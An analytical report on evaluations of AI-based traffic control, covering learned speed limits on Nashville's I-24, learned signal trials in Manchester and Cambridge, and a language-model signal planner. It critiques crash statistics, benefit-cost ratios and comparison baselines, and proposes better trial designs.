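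Those percentages are hard to interpret. Suppose the system makes 100 recommendations and five of them are bad. A technician who accepts all 100 gets a perfect score, while one who rejects the five bad ones appears to be resisting the system. A better measure would count how many bad recommendations technicians accepted and how many good ones they rejected, but someone would have to judge afterwards whether each recommendation was good. The evaluation lists "human biases" as a risk, but the term there refers to the bias of people who want the project to look successful, not that of technicians who trust the software too much.

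The evaluators did expect technicians to notice one kind of bad advice, which is advice that keeps reversing. When a system sends drivers to a quieter road, that road can fill up, so the system sends them back. On an earlier project on Long Island, these reversals were so severe that engineers had to correct them before the evaluation could continue. Castro and Barbour want the Nashville software to damp them, so that technicians don't get one instruction and then the opposite two minutes later. This would be better for traffic, but if the software only hid the reversals, technicians would lose a sign that something was wrong.

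Technicians gave positive feedback and found that the system made their work more efficient. However, this shows little about how they handle recommended diversions, because the evaluation left out the diversion system after construction on the side roads ran more than a year late. Most of the evaluation's evidence concerns speed limits, which do not require technicians' approval.

The speed limit signs may also alert control room staff to crashes. On average, the signs respond to a crash nine minutes before anyone reports it to the control room. Castro and Barbour compared the year after the signs went live in June 2023 with the year before. The share of crashes that the control room logged rose by 7%, and the time it took to detect them fell by 7%. They think this is probably because staff could now see congestion and changing speed limits more easily.

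The learned policy can account for only part of the benefit, because it replaced the rule-based program for just the last 15 weeks of that year, and staff can use a change in the signs as a cue whichever program causes it. Relying on this cue also creates a new weakness. If a false radar reading leaves the signs at 70 during a queue, staff who have learned to look for a change will see nothing unusual, so the same fault would cause the controller's mistake and hide it from the people who are supposed to catch it. Cameras and calls from drivers don't depend on the radar, so they remain useful even if the signs are usually faster.

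Loss of skill is a slower problem. Castro and Barbour explain that the system should improve its recommendations by learning from the choices of technicians, who know which diversions work and which areas to avoid. This works well while technicians make up their own minds, but if they come to accept most recommendations out of habit, the system will increasingly learn from its own earlier advice. Newer staff may also never acquire the local knowledge that made the first technicians' choices useful to learn from.

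This would show up in how well technicians manage without the system, not in any of the evaluation's performance measures. TDOT decided against switching the system off for comparisons because it did not want to deprive drivers of the benefits. That is reasonable on a live highway, but the control room could run the same comparison as a drill. Technicians would work through recordings of past incidents, some with recommendations and some without, and supervisors would compare the results from year to year. A few recommendations should be deliberately wrong, since otherwise technicians could do well just by agreeing.

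## Did the Nashville system make the road safer? Two evaluations compared

The learned policy on Interstate 24 warns drivers of slow traffic more reliably than the rule-based program it replaced. It is unknown whether the policy prevents more crashes, because the published crash studies cover the signs as a whole, and often everything else TDOT installed around the same time.

Two reports for TDOT give very different estimates of that package's benefits. In July 2025, Castro and Barbour estimated $4.98 in benefits for every dollar spent. Three months later, a University of Tennessee study by Gu and Han (2025), *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, estimated $1.13.

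### Warnings judged by cameras and by radar

Zhang and colleagues tested the warnings on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, on the westbound stretch where cameras track individual vehicles. They turned the camera data into a detailed map of speeds in each lane and sent an imaginary car through it every 15 seconds. If the car dropped below 30 mph between two signs, they counted a missed warning if the sign it had just passed showed anything above 30, even 40. A sign showing 30 counted as a false warning if the car stayed above 40 mph until the next sign.

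| Controller | Data it worked from | Data that judged it | Correct warnings | False warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Radar | Cameras | 88.6% | 1.6% |
| Rule-based | Radar | Cameras | 74.4% | 1.7% |
| Learned | Radar | Radar | 98.0% | 8.0% |
| Learned | Cameras, lanes averaged | Cameras | 94.0% | 0.8% |
| Learned | Cameras, lane by lane | Cameras | 96.1% | 1.6% |

Judged against the camera data, the learned policy missed 11.4% of the warnings it should have given, compared with 25.6% for the rule-based program. Both had almost the same share of false warnings, so the learned policy did not get its higher score by showing 30 mph indiscriminately.

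The comparison favours the learned policy because its training reward heavily penalised showing anything but 30 in congestion, which is close to what this test measures. The rule-based program was designed to show a limit near the actual speed of traffic. It also ran open-loop, on traffic that was responding to the learned policy's signs. Still, a driver approaching a queue needs the warning whatever the program was designed to do, and a gap of 14 percentage points is large.

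The 98.0% comes from the same policy on the same mornings. The radar readings are spaced out along the road and averaged over 90 seconds, so a short wave of braking can pass without pulling the average below 30 mph, and the policy then gives no warning. If the same readings are also used to judge whether traffic was slow, the missed warning isn't counted. The spacing and averaging probably explain the false warnings too, since many of the 30 mph warnings that looked needless on radar were correct according to the cameras.

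Zhang and colleagues ran this comparison deliberately and caution that the radar result is too optimistic. Most agencies have no such cameras, so they could produce only the optimistic figure. When given camera data as input, the policy missed 6.0% of warnings instead of 11.4%, so better sensors alone could remove almost half of its misses.

The evidence that the learned policy responds faster to unexpected congestion is broader, covering both directions and nearly six months. Zhang and colleagues marked 546 episodes by hand and reported a 75% improvement in response time over the rule-based program, which implies an average response of about half a minute.

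### The 26% fall in crashes

A better warning prevents a crash only if drivers act on it. Zhang and colleagues compared crashes in the year before and the year after the signs went live on 20 June 2023. They counted a sign as active when it showed a speed limit below its maximum.

| Crashes per month | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest sign active | 18.4 | 15.8 | −14% |
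| Nearest sign inactive | 23.6 | 26.5 | +12% |
| Total | 42.0 | 42.3 | +1% |
| Secondary crashes | 7.2 | 3.6 | −50% |

The total is not in their table, but it can be calculated from the first two rows. They claim in their abstract that the speed-limit system cut the crash rate by 26%, which matches none of the rows. Most likely, someone added 14 and 12, although percentages of different totals cannot be added.

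There is a reasonable argument behind the sum. An inactive sign cannot warn anyone, so the 12% rise might show what would have happened everywhere without the signs. On that assumption, the 18.4 crashes would have become

18.4 × 26.5 / 23.6 = 20.7

and the actual 15.8 is 24% lower. But that is a fall only in crashes near active signs. Over the whole corridor, the same reasoning gives about 47 expected crashes a month against 42 actual ones, a fall of 10%. Simply allowing for the 6.6% growth in traffic gives about 5%.

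Even the 10% figure depends on putting each crash in the right row. For the year after launch, the researchers used the signs' own logs. The signs didn't exist the year before, so the researchers ran old radar data through the control algorithm to work out when signs would have been active. TDOT replaced or added much of the radar between March and May 2023, and Gu and Han found that the old units often reported speeds well above or below those from vehicles' own location data. If the old readings led the algorithm to show signs as active too often, some crashes from that year were counted in the wrong row. Moving fewer than three crashes a month to the other row would remove both the fall and the rise.

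The count is also limited to crashes that caused visible unexpected congestion and appeared in the control room's records, about 500 a year. The state's crash database has about 1,800 a year for a somewhat longer stretch. But the control room recorded a larger share of crashes after the signs went live, which would hide part of any real improvement.

None of this measures the learned policy, which was live for only the last three and a half months of the "after" year. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they combined both controllers' results to get a larger sample and avoid seasonal effects, and they call the results preliminary. But their abstract gives the 26% right after the learned policy's own results, so a reader could easily credit it to the policy.

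### Crashes while the learned policy was live

Castro and Barbour came closer to separating the controllers' effects. They divided the period after launch into three phases and compared each with the same dates in earlier years.

| Phase | All crashes | Rear-end crashes | Serious-injury crashes | Westbound travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–September 2023: signs live, before the AI software | −18% | −17% | 6 to 4 | +3% |
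| September 2023–February 2024: AI software using written rules | −1% | 0% | 14 to 17 | +2% |
| March–December 2024: learned policy | −16% | −23% | 27 to 30 | +7% |

Primary crashes, shown in the first column, reportedly fell from 1,528 to 1,283 in the learned phase, compared with a 1% fall in the preceding phase. But crashes had also fallen by 18% in the summer of 2023, before the AI software was setting limits, so the results do not follow the change of controller. The phases also cover different seasons. Rear-end crashes, which the signs are mainly meant to prevent, fell most under the learned policy, and this is the best crash evidence in its favour. Figures for the same months on a comparison road would make that evidence much stronger.

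The cost of crashes rose by 14% in the learned phase, from $235.6 million to $268.0 million. Castro and Barbour attribute this mainly to the extra serious injuries, but the dollar values they use for crashes do not support that. Three more serious-injury crashes at $1.25 million each and one fewer fatal crash at $13.2 million would have lowered the total by about $9 million. Less serious injuries would have to account for the whole increase, even though there were 245 fewer crashes. The 14% rise may therefore come from an error or from counting people instead of crashes, and it is weak evidence against the policy.

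### Where the two reports disagree

| | Castro and Barbour | Gu and Han |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit-cost ratio | 4.98 | 1.13 |
| Secondary crashes | Down 50% | Down 13.8% in the text, 18.3% in the table |
| Travel time | About unchanged | Longer at peak hours |
| Congestion | Little improvement, smoother flow | Starts 20–30 minutes earlier, lasts 30–60 minutes longer |

**Secondary crashes** follow from an earlier crash, often at the back of its queue. Castro and Barbour took the 50% from the same one-year count that Zhang and colleagues published. Gu and Han counted any crash that happened within two miles of an earlier crash that crews had not yet cleared. Their total fell from 213 in the two years before the signs to 174 in the two years after, a drop of 18.3%. The 13.8% in their text appears to be a mistake.

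Much of the gap comes from how the researchers identified these crashes, because the gap remains when the two evaluations are compared over almost the same periods. In the first year after launch, Gu and Han's count fell by 20%, from 97 to 78, while the Vanderbilt count halved.

Gu and Han's second year is more relevant to the learned policy, which should have been live throughout. Secondary crashes rose back to 96, almost the same as in the last year without signs. Traffic had grown, and random variation in numbers this small could explain much of the change, but a lasting 50% reduction looks unlikely.

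Their headline claim, that secondary crashes fell from 7.72% to 6.61% of all crashes after the signs went live, is wrong. Both figures come from the two years before that. Pooling their yearly counts for each period gives a fall from 7.2% to 5.7%.

Castro and Barbour's average travel times appear to cover the whole day, since they imply speeds above 60 mph on the most congested highway in Tennessee. Gu and Han looked at peak hours, when the westbound trip took 26.1 minutes in the year to June 2022, 29.7 the next year, 32.5 in the first year with signs and 31.4 in the second. They credit the signs with slowing the rise, but this is a guess because they had no comparison road for travel times.

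Castro and Barbour's claim of no change also rests partly on a doubtful figure. In their overall summary, what appears to be the westbound trip became 5% quicker even though its average speed fell by 3%. Their separate figures for each phase show the trip getting slower every time.

Gu and Han suggest that the longer congestion comes from the signs' cautious settings, but more traffic is an equally plausible cause. They report that westbound distance driven grew by 10.3%, although the daily totals beside that figure rise from 1.37 million to 1.45 million miles, which is about 6%.

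Simulations predict much larger benefits than drivers have experienced. *Making Highway Performance Measures Actionable* (2026) estimates that ideal speed limits could have removed 58.5% of delay on a 5.6-kilometre stretch of the corridor, or between half a minute and two minutes per vehicle on congested days. However, the limits actually posted must stay close to the current speed of traffic, and many drivers ignore them.

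### From 4.98 to 1.13

Both teams valued the crashes they thought the project had prevented and compared the result with its cost. Castro and Barbour estimated a net benefit of $30.4 million a year. Over 15 years, discounted at 3.1% a year, this is worth 12.2 times the annual amount:

30.36 × 12.22 / 74.54 = 4.98

Gu and Han instead spread the construction cost over ten years at 7%, added $1 million a year for running costs, and divided the annual crash savings by the total:

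10.75 / (8.52 + 1.00) = 1.13

Discounting makes later benefits count for less. A dollar saved ten years from now is worth 74 cents at 3.1% and 51 cents at 7%. Each team cites federal guidance for its rate.

Replacing Castro and Barbour's assumptions with Gu and Han's, one at a time, shows how much each one matters:

| Change, added to those above it | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Castro and Barbour's result | 4.98 |
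| Ten years at 7%, not 15 years at 3.1% | 2.86 |
| No savings from reduced delay | 2.71 |
| No value for preventing fatal crashes | 1.47 |
| Gu and Han's values for other crashes | 1.82 |
| Gu and Han's estimate of crashes prevented | 0.92 |
| Gu and Han's lower project cost | 1.14 |
| Running costs counted as a cost, not a lost benefit | 1.13 |

The size of each step depends on the order of the steps, but here the time span and discount rate, which have nothing to do with what happened on the road, account for more than half of the gap. The different values for non-fatal crashes narrow the gap, mainly because Gu and Han put a lower price on serious-injury crashes, and Castro and Barbour's method found about seven more of those a year than expected.

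Castro and Barbour counted one fewer fatal crash a year, worth $13.2 million, or 44% of all their crash savings. They got that figure by rounding 8.8 fatal crashes a year up to 9 before comparing them with the 8 that followed. Without rounding, their method gives a reduction of about 0.56 fatal crashes a year, and the benefit-cost ratio falls from 4.98 to about 4.0.

Gu and Han left out deaths because the numbers were too small to support a conclusion. This was sensible, but it also made their result look better, because they recorded seven fatal crashes after launch when their model predicted about three.

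The two teams also used different methods to estimate how many crashes were prevented. Castro and Barbour compared I-24 with two other Nashville highways, I-65 and I-40. Crashes fell by 2% on I-24 and rose by 13% on the other two, so they credited the project with a 15% reduction. This is better than counting crashes on I-24 alone, but the result depends heavily on the choice of comparison road, because crashes rose by almost 20% on I-65 and less than 9% on I-40.

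Gu and Han used a statistical model, with parts of the same highways as comparisons, to predict what would have happened on I-24 without the signs. Their table adds up to about 2,479 predicted crashes and 2,330 actual ones, a 6% reduction.

### The 18.1% figure

In July 2026, the U.S. Department of Transportation published *Signal System Upgrades at Intersections on Tennessee’s I-24 Smart Corridor*, a summary for other agencies of Gu and Han's work. It reports an 18.1% fall in total crashes. In Gu and Han's report, 18.1% is the fall in suspected serious-injury crashes, of which there were only a few dozen. Their table implies a 6% fall in all crashes, so the summary's figure is three times as large.

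Even the figure for serious injuries is uncertain. The table lists 34 crashes after launch against a prediction of 29.32, which would be an increase, yet it records a reduction of 5.32. That reduction would be correct if the 34 were a misprint for 24. If 34 is right, the project prevented no serious-injury crashes, and correcting the savings lowers the benefit-cost ratio on Gu and Han's assumptions from 1.13 to about 0.75, so the project would not pay for itself.

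Another problem is that Gu and Han's total crash count falls from 2,750 to 2,330 in their table of crashes by severity but rises from 2,970 to 3,046 in their table of secondary crashes. The tables may cover different stretches of road, but Gu and Han do not explain the difference.

### Who counted, and with what data

Stantec, an engineering firm, managed the project and led the evaluation that found a ratio of 4.98. Vanderbilt developed the AI, ran the camera system and carried out the crash analysis behind the 14% and 50% figures. Castro and Barbour repeated those figures, and then the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) put the 14% in its headline and left out the 12% rise. The 14% in all three places comes from one count by the developers, so its repetition is not independent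 confirmation.

The people who chose which results to highlight had an interest in the project's success, and an outside evaluator might not have led with the 26% figure. Their interest does not make the results false, and they also published unfavorable ones. Zhang and colleagues reported the camera comparison that lowered their own policy's score from 98.0% to 88.6%, and Castro and Barbour reported the increases in travel time and serious injuries.

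Gu and Han were more independent because they did not build the controller, but TDOT paid for their study and they describe themselves as part of the project team. They report that consultants and contractors hold much of the operational data, which makes access "circuitous" for impartial evaluations. They also had limited access to the AI system and did not evaluate it. They date its deployment to late summer 2025, more than a year later than both Vanderbilt and TDOT's project report do. Outsiders have little chance of checking the controller's effect if researchers working for the agency can be unsure when it went live.

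The crash records are incomplete. Over about five months, Castro and Barbour compared them with crashes the cameras detected on their 4.2-mile stretch. The control room's database contained 56% of those crashes and the state crash database contained 45%. More than a third appeared in neither database.

Missing crashes distort a before-and-after comparison only if the share that goes unrecorded changes. For example, if the state database had recorded 45% of crashes before the signs were installed and 50% after, a real fall of 10% would look like no change. The effects in dispute are about that size, so an evaluator would need to know the recording rate for both periods.

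### A test of the learned policy

Neither benefit-cost ratio could show whether the learned policy is worth having, even with perfect data. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *The Total Cost to Deploy ITS Improvements* (2026), the AI system accounted for about $5.8 million of the $74.5 million total. Most of the rest paid for equipment that the rule-based program could also use, so the relevant comparison is between the two controllers on the same signs.

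TDOT objected to switching the system off because drivers would lose the benefits. That objection doesn't apply to a test in which the signs stay on and only the program choosing the limits changes. TDOT could choose at random each week which controller runs, and switch during the night, when traffic is light and nearly every sign shows its maximum. Over a year, both controllers would face similar weather, roadworks and traffic growth. Both should run under the same safety guards, so that differences in the guards don't affect the comparison.

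The evaluators should count every crash, not just those near active signs, because each controller decides when a sign becomes active. The evaluators should use camera footage, where it exists, to find crashes without knowing which controller was running. An outside team should hold the data from the start and publish its main measures before seeing any results.

Crashes alone would give a slow answer. With about 1,800 recorded crashes a year, each controller would have about 900, and the random error in comparing them would be roughly

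√(1/900 + 1/900) = 4.7%

The true difference would have to be nearly three times that, or about 13%, to have an 80% chance of being detected. Detecting a 6% difference would take about five years. With fewer than 100 secondary crashes a year, a one-year test could miss even a large effect.

The cameras could give useful results much sooner. Every day they record hard braking and sudden differences in speed between neighbouring cars, which are far more common than crashes. If the learned policy's better warnings change how people drive, these measures should differ within months between the weeks when it runs and the weeks when the rule-based program runs. If the measures don't differ, the extra correct warnings are probably doing little for safety.

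## What field trials of learned traffic signals have shown

Learned traffic signals are easier to evaluate than the Nashville speed limits because their main purpose is to save time. An evaluator can measure thousands of journeys through a junction in a day, while crashes take years to accumulate. Trials in England since 2020 have reported journey times between 1% and 30% shorter than under existing control. The best-known figure, 23%, comes from a comparison with timings of unknown quality, while the 1% comes from a pilot that mainly compared the learned controller with a freshly recalibrated conventional one.

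### Greater Manchester, 2020 and 2021

VivaCity, the company behind the English trials, trains its policy in a traffic simulator and then feeds it live data from roadside cameras. Its first junction, on Manchester's inner ring road, went live in January 2020 and two neighbouring ones followed in mid-2020, as Dron reported in *Vivacity demos AI junction control* (2021). The company planned to reach 15 junctions by summer 2021. Its chief executive, Mark Nicholson, told Dron that journeys were typically shorter but declined to give figures. The pandemic had made comparisons with normal traffic difficult.

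In simulation results published later that year, the policy cut average waiting time by 45% across six junctions, compared with vehicle-actuated or similar control. Early results on the street showed journeys 30% shorter on key routes, according to VivaCity's account in Highways News. *Vivacity’s Smart Junctions Journey for Traffic Signals*, an article by the company in Future Transport News, reports that AI can cut journey times through a junction "by an average of 23%", a later figure that VivaCity still advertises.

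VivaCity elsewhere describes this as a reduction "across a single junction", so it is not an average over all the trial sites. Connecting Cambridgeshire reports that the result came from Salford in 2021, after four years of trials at 15 junctions. On its early adopter programme page, VivaCity now describes the improvement as "up to 23%", which is safer wording.

The existing system at the Salford junction was probably SCOOT, the adaptive system with handwritten rules. David Watts, an engineer at Transport for Greater Manchester (TfGM), told Searles in an interview that the trial area was one of the city region's larger SCOOT areas. None of these accounts states when TfGM had last recalibrated the timings there.

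That omission matters because of something else the company wrote in 2021. It called it well known that SCOOT's performance degrades over time, often by up to 30%, and added that many authorities cannot afford the manual work of recalibrating it. If that means journeys take 30% longer, recalibration alone would shorten them by

30 / 130 = 23%

The match is a coincidence, and there is no evidence that the Salford junction was in such a poor state. But by the company's own estimate, neglect can be severe enough to explain all of the company's best-known result.

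The accounts also don't say how many days the comparison covered. Thousands of cars that pass through a junction on the same day share the same weather, roadworks and traffic, so the number of days matters more than the number of cars. Restrictions came and went in 2021, so two sets of days could differ a great deal.

### Salford, 2022

VivaCity, TfGM and a network company, Weaver Labs, ran a later trial to find out whether a private 5G network could connect the cameras at traffic signals more cheaply than cables. Their project report, UKTIN's *Smart Junctions 5G* (2023), describes the method and compares the learned controller with a SCOOT baseline at three sites in June and July 2022.

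Cameras at 14 points read number plates and converted them into anonymous codes. Software matched the codes upstream and downstream of each site to calculate each vehicle's travel time. It excluded vehicles that seemed to have stopped or made a detour, using the same rules for both controllers.

| Site | Days under learned control | Journey time compared with SCOOT |
|---|---|---|
| Two four-arm junctions 150 metres apart | Wednesday, Thursday and Friday | −13% |
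| Pedestrian crossings by the university, on 4G | Friday | −5% |
| The same crossings, on 5G | Wednesday | −6% |

The SCOOT figures are averages for the same weekdays over the whole period, two months at the junctions and six weeks at the crossings. The learned controller's figures appear to come from three days at the junctions and one day for each test at the crossings. The project had lasted almost two years, according to CiTTi Magazine's *Smart junctions 5G project cuts congestion and emissions in Manchester*, but the 5G equipment first came online in May 2022, which left little time for testing.

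The two tests at the crossings give a rough idea of how much chance could affect such short trials. Journeys were 3% quicker on the 5G day than on the 4G day, although the 5G cameras had an acceptable connection for only 60.8% of that week, compared with 95% or more at the two junctions on 4G. A controller that receives less data should do worse, as the project team expected. The team suggests that 5G responded faster during the peak, when it was stable, but cautions that it compared few journeys. It is at least as likely that the 5G day was a little quieter. The 5G test also came towards the end of the period, when fewer students may have been using the crossings.

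According to the report, each 1% cut in journey time at a single junction saves road users an estimated £45,000 a year. An error of three percentage points would therefore overstate or understate the benefit of buying the system by £135,000 a year.

The 13% result is more convincing because it is larger and covers more days. The project team attribute it to the layout, because a four-arm junction gives a controller more choices than a set of pedestrian crossings does. But the report does not state how well tuned SCOOT was, and the company selling the alternative did the analysis. TfGM's own description of the system, *Smart Junctions*, contains no results.

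### Cambridge

The Cambridge pilot tested the same supplier's controller against a stronger baseline. MOVA (Microprocessor Optimised Vehicle Actuation) is a British system that uses handwritten rules to decide when each green ends, usually at a single junction. Connecting Cambridgeshire's *Smart Signals Pilot presentation 21 July 2021* (2021) lists two test areas. The Robin Hood junction ran on MOVA, independently of its neighbours, and the busy Hills Road area ran on SCOOT. The pilot was due to last 12 months after the sensors were installed. The planned measures included bus and car journey times and waiting times for cyclists and pedestrians.

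For motor traffic, the learned controller roughly matched MOVA. Nicholson described journey times as similar to those under "a top-performing recalibrated MOVA8 system", and Connecting Cambridgeshire reports that the two managed congestion equally well. VivaCity's *Hello Cambridgeshire and Peterborough!* reports a 1% local reduction in journey time and a larger benefit for pedestrians when the system gave them priority.

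These summaries do not give the number of journeys or a margin of error, so readers cannot tell a 1% gain from no gain. An outside evaluator assessed the algorithm, but the three key findings VivaCity listed from that evaluation after a conference talk were all about the cameras. The findings were that the cameras were as accurate as wire loops by day and night and recorded more about how people behaved.

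The cameras and the learned controller are separate purchases. According to a longer version of VivaCity's summary, the pilot compared cameras with loops as detectors and, separately, the learned controller with vehicle actuation, MOVA and SCOOT. If a crowd of pedestrians gets a quicker green because a camera has counted them, a conventional controller connected to the same camera might provide much of the same benefit. A test of what learning adds would have to give both controllers the same data and the same priorities among road users.

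According to ITS UK's *VivaCity launches new AI signal control technology to optimise travel network performance*, VivaCity has since begun selling a product that sends camera data to a city's existing control system, and Leeds has more than 180 of the sensors. TfGM has also worked with the company at 12 junctions in Hindley and Chorlton, where cameras help staff analyse traffic and adjust signals, according to ITS UK's *Greater Manchester 5G Smart Decarbonisation Network*.

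None of these sources states which controller runs the Manchester or Cambridge sites today. VivaCity calls Smart Junctions, the learned controller in these trials, the "predecessor" of its current products. Its history of the Cambridge partnership dates the signals trial to 2020–2022 and then records a permanent monitoring network. This would be consistent with Cambridge keeping the cameras and returning its signals to conventional control.

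### A language model in a Chinese city

A more recent trial used a language model. *Traffic-R1* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the model, which is fairly small, with 3 billion parameters. It takes a written description of the queues at a junction, generates written reasoning and selects the traffic movements that should get the next green. The researchers first trained it on 3,000 traffic situations with actions approved by human experts, then on a simulated grid of 16 junctions. The paper appeared at a leading language-technology conference in July 2026.

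The deployment is more cautious than the paper's abstract suggests in stating that the model "now manages signals affecting over 55,000 drivers daily". Each day a separate program uses the past 30 days of data to forecast the next day's traffic at ten junctions. The language model drafts a timing plan from the forecast, and experts at the traffic authority review the plan before it is used. The model responds to live traffic only during incidents, and then under supervision. The researchers say that regulatory and safety requirements made full direct control infeasible.

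For routine traffic, people decide whether to use the model's suggested timing plans. The trial is therefore evidence about a tool for drafting those plans, not about how a learned policy performs when it controls each green light directly.

The design of the trial is better than most. For six weeks, the city alternated weekly between the model's plans and manual control by operators, and the researchers compared weekday evening peaks:

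| | Manual | Traffic-R1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average queue | 34.5 | 31.3 | −9.3% |
| Longest queue | 50.3 | 48.1 | −4.4% |
| Staff time per day | Over 2 hours | Over half an hour | About −75% |

Alternating the methods week by week protects the comparison from gradual changes in traffic. But each method ran for only three weeks, or at most 15 evenings, and Zou and colleagues give no margin of error. The saving in staff time is the clearest result, since it is too large for a quiet week to explain. Manual control is also an unusual baseline, so a city that already has adaptive signals such as SCOOT or MOVA could not assume the same reduction in queues.

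### How the baseline changes the result

Suppose a trip through a junction takes 100 seconds under timings that nobody has checked for years. A learned controller cuts it to 77 seconds, and the supplier reports a 23% gain. The city then finds that an engineer could have cut the trip to 80 seconds by retiming the old system. Retiming alone would have saved 20 of the 23 seconds, or 87%. The learned controller saves a further 3 seconds, or 3.8% of the 80-second trip.

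In general, if the learned controller saves a share g of the original time and retiming would save a share r, the gain over a retimed system is

1 − (1 − g) / (1 − r)

With g at 23%, the gain shrinks quickly as the old timings get worse:

| Saving from retiming alone | Gain from the learned controller after retiming |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23.0% |
| 10% | 14.4% |
| 15% | 9.4% |
| 20% | 3.8% |
| 23% | 0% |

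Nobody has published r for the Salford junction, so its place in this table is unknown. The Cambridge trial is the only English trial known to have recalibrated the comparison controller first, and it found almost no gain for motor traffic. This result fits the explanation, although the sites also differed in layout and traffic.

The simulations of Traffic-R1 show the same effect with the learned controller and the traffic held constant. Across five sets of traffic data from two Chinese cities, average travel time was 21 to 44% shorter than under fixed timings. It was only 1 to 7% shorter than under MaxPressure, a handwritten rule that gives the green light to the movement with the most queue pressure.

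Conventional systems can also produce large improvements. In a funding bid, Greater Manchester Combined Authority expected SCOOT or MOVA to cut delays at junctions by up to 15%. Pittsburgh's Surtrac, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed, is adaptive but not learned, because it plans its greens with an optimisation method that engineers wrote. VivaCity itself says the Pittsburgh system cut waits by up to 40% and vehicle emissions by up to 20%. These figures show that a large improvement over a city's previous signals is no sign that learning was responsible. They don't establish that Surtrac is better than a learned controller, because they are second-hand best cases with no stated baseline.

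The choice of measure also changes the percentage. Suppose a trip through a junction takes 60 seconds, including 30 seconds of waiting, and a new controller cuts the wait to 18 seconds. The supplier could report this as a 20% cut in journey time or a 40% cut in waiting time.

A supplier could fairly reply that many drivers face neglected timings, and that if a city will never pay for retiming, its drivers really do get the 23% saving. That is a good argument for replacing the old timings, but the city still has to compare the price of the new system with the price of an engineer's time. The case for the learned controller would be stronger if it stayed well tuned without further work, because the city would avoid paying for recalibration every few years. Watts hoped for this in Manchester, telling Searles that the AI should be able to detect changes in traffic by itself. Whether it can do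 so depends on how a trained policy performs in traffic that differs from its training data.

### Traffic unlike the training data

The best evidence on how a learned policy handles unfamiliar traffic is a simulation study by Kwesiga and colleagues. They trained a policy on a single traffic pattern and scored how much other patterns differed from it, from 0 (identical) to 1 (entirely different). The policy performed poorly on a pattern that scored 0.60, but on one that scored 0.22 it still beat an actuated signal on most movements.

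The baseline was strict because the actuated signal was retimed for each new traffic pattern, while the learned policies were left unchanged. A real city would often leave the old timings in place for years, so a learned policy might compare better on the street than in this test. Even against this baseline, the other learned policy, trained on three patterns, did better than the retimed signal on most movements. This is notable because the learned controller in Cambridge did not clearly do so.

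The reported savings of 11 to 32% came from a hypothetical junction with no right turns, where the policy always knew exactly how many vehicles were in each lane. The researchers also kept traffic between about half of the junction's capacity and slightly above capacity, because the choice of controller matters less outside that range. On a nearly empty road, minimum green times determine most of the timing, and in severe congestion, most greens run to their maximum. The savings therefore apply to the hours when a better controller helps most, and the average over a whole day would be lower.

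Broader training took little extra work. The policy trained on three patterns levelled off after about 1,250 simulated hours, compared with fewer than 500 for the other policy. A city could reasonably require a supplier to train its policy on school holidays, roadworks and match days. The city could then test the policy on patterns the supplier has not seen.

Zou and colleagues report much worse failures when learned controllers move to new places. In their simulations, five earlier systems trained on one road network often did worse than fixed timings on another. But these figures are poor evidence of how badly the older systems adapt, because they show a pattern that Zou and colleagues do not explain. They also list average travel times for the same five systems after training on the test networks, which gives 25 pairs of times, all reported to a hundredth of a second. In 24 of the pairs,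 the two times differ by an exact whole number of seconds, often 100, 200 or 400. Separate simulation runs would produce such a difference in about one pair in a hundred.

The test of unusual incidents is more informative about Traffic-R1 itself. The model received 200 written descriptions based on traffic authorities' records, such as a crash in one lane or a school bus loading children, and its choices were compared with what traffic managers had done. It agreed with them 85% of the time, while random choice scored 25%. That is good for a small model, but Traffic-R1 still chose differently from the managers in about 30 incidents, so the city's decision to keep an expert watching during incidents looks sensible.

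The pandemic could have tested how well the AI adapts in real traffic. Watts said that lockdowns let TfGM observe how it responded to vast changes in traffic, but gave no figures. Comparing journey times before and after each change in lockdown rules, at junctions with learned control and similar ones with SCOOT, would be more useful than another simulation.

### Had anyone deployed a learned signal?

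The first learned signal went live in Manchester in 2020, so Jiang and colleagues were mistaken when they claimed in 2024 that nobody had deployed one. Their claim is closer to the truth if "deployed" means that a city relies on the system as its permanent controller. Watts described the Manchester system as still in development, and after the 2022 trial UKTIN listed more street tests and work to turn the system into a finished product among the next steps. Zou and colleagues were more accurate in 2025 when they wrote that field deployment "remains rare".

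Researchers may have overlooked the English trials because the results appeared mostly in trade magazines, conference talks and the supplier's own publications. Other cities would also find the results hard to use, because few of these accounts give the number of days tested or the condition of the old signal timings.

VivaCity's early adopter programme offers independent validation by a consultant and monthly reports comparing its algorithm with the existing system. A city considering a trial now could also require that an engineer retime the existing system before the trial starts and that both controllers receive the same camera data. If the learned controller still saves 5% after several months of alternating weekly with the existing system, the city will have better evidence for buying it than the 23% saving from Salford.

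## What the public sees and is told

Drivers on Interstate 24 see the speed limit on a sign, and pedestrians see how long a light stays red, but neither group can see the program that sets the limit or times the light. They depend on the agency to tell them about it. The agency learns what they think mainly from their behavior and complaints, and it can easily misread both.

### Do drivers obey the signs?

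Gu and Han measured compliance with the variable speed limits between September 2023 and April 2024. For each lane, they compared the posted limit with the average speed recorded by the nearest radar unit over 30 seconds, then calculated the share of peak-hour intervals in which traffic complied. As worded, their definition counts traffic as compliant only if it is less than 5 mph below the limit, so traffic averaging 20 mph where the limit is 30 would not comply. They probably meant to allow speeds up to 5 mph over the limit, because otherwise the slow lane would be unlikely to have such a high compliance rate.

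Compliance was nearly perfect in the slow lane, typically above 80% in the lane next to it, and lowest and most erratic in the fast lane. Drivers heading into Nashville in the morning complied less than those going home in the afternoon, which Gu and Han attribute to commuters hurrying to work.

Much of the difference in compliance between lanes could appear even if no driver read the signs. Every lane gets the same limit, and the system keeps that limit close to the actual speed of traffic. Suppose four equally busy lanes are moving at 58, 48, 44 and 34 mph. The average is 46, so the sign shows 50. Drivers in the fast lane then count as disobeying the limit and those in the other three as obeying it, although nobody has changed speed. Gu and Han also found compliance highest in the slow lane and lowest in the fast lane outside peak hours, when there is usually no reduced limit.

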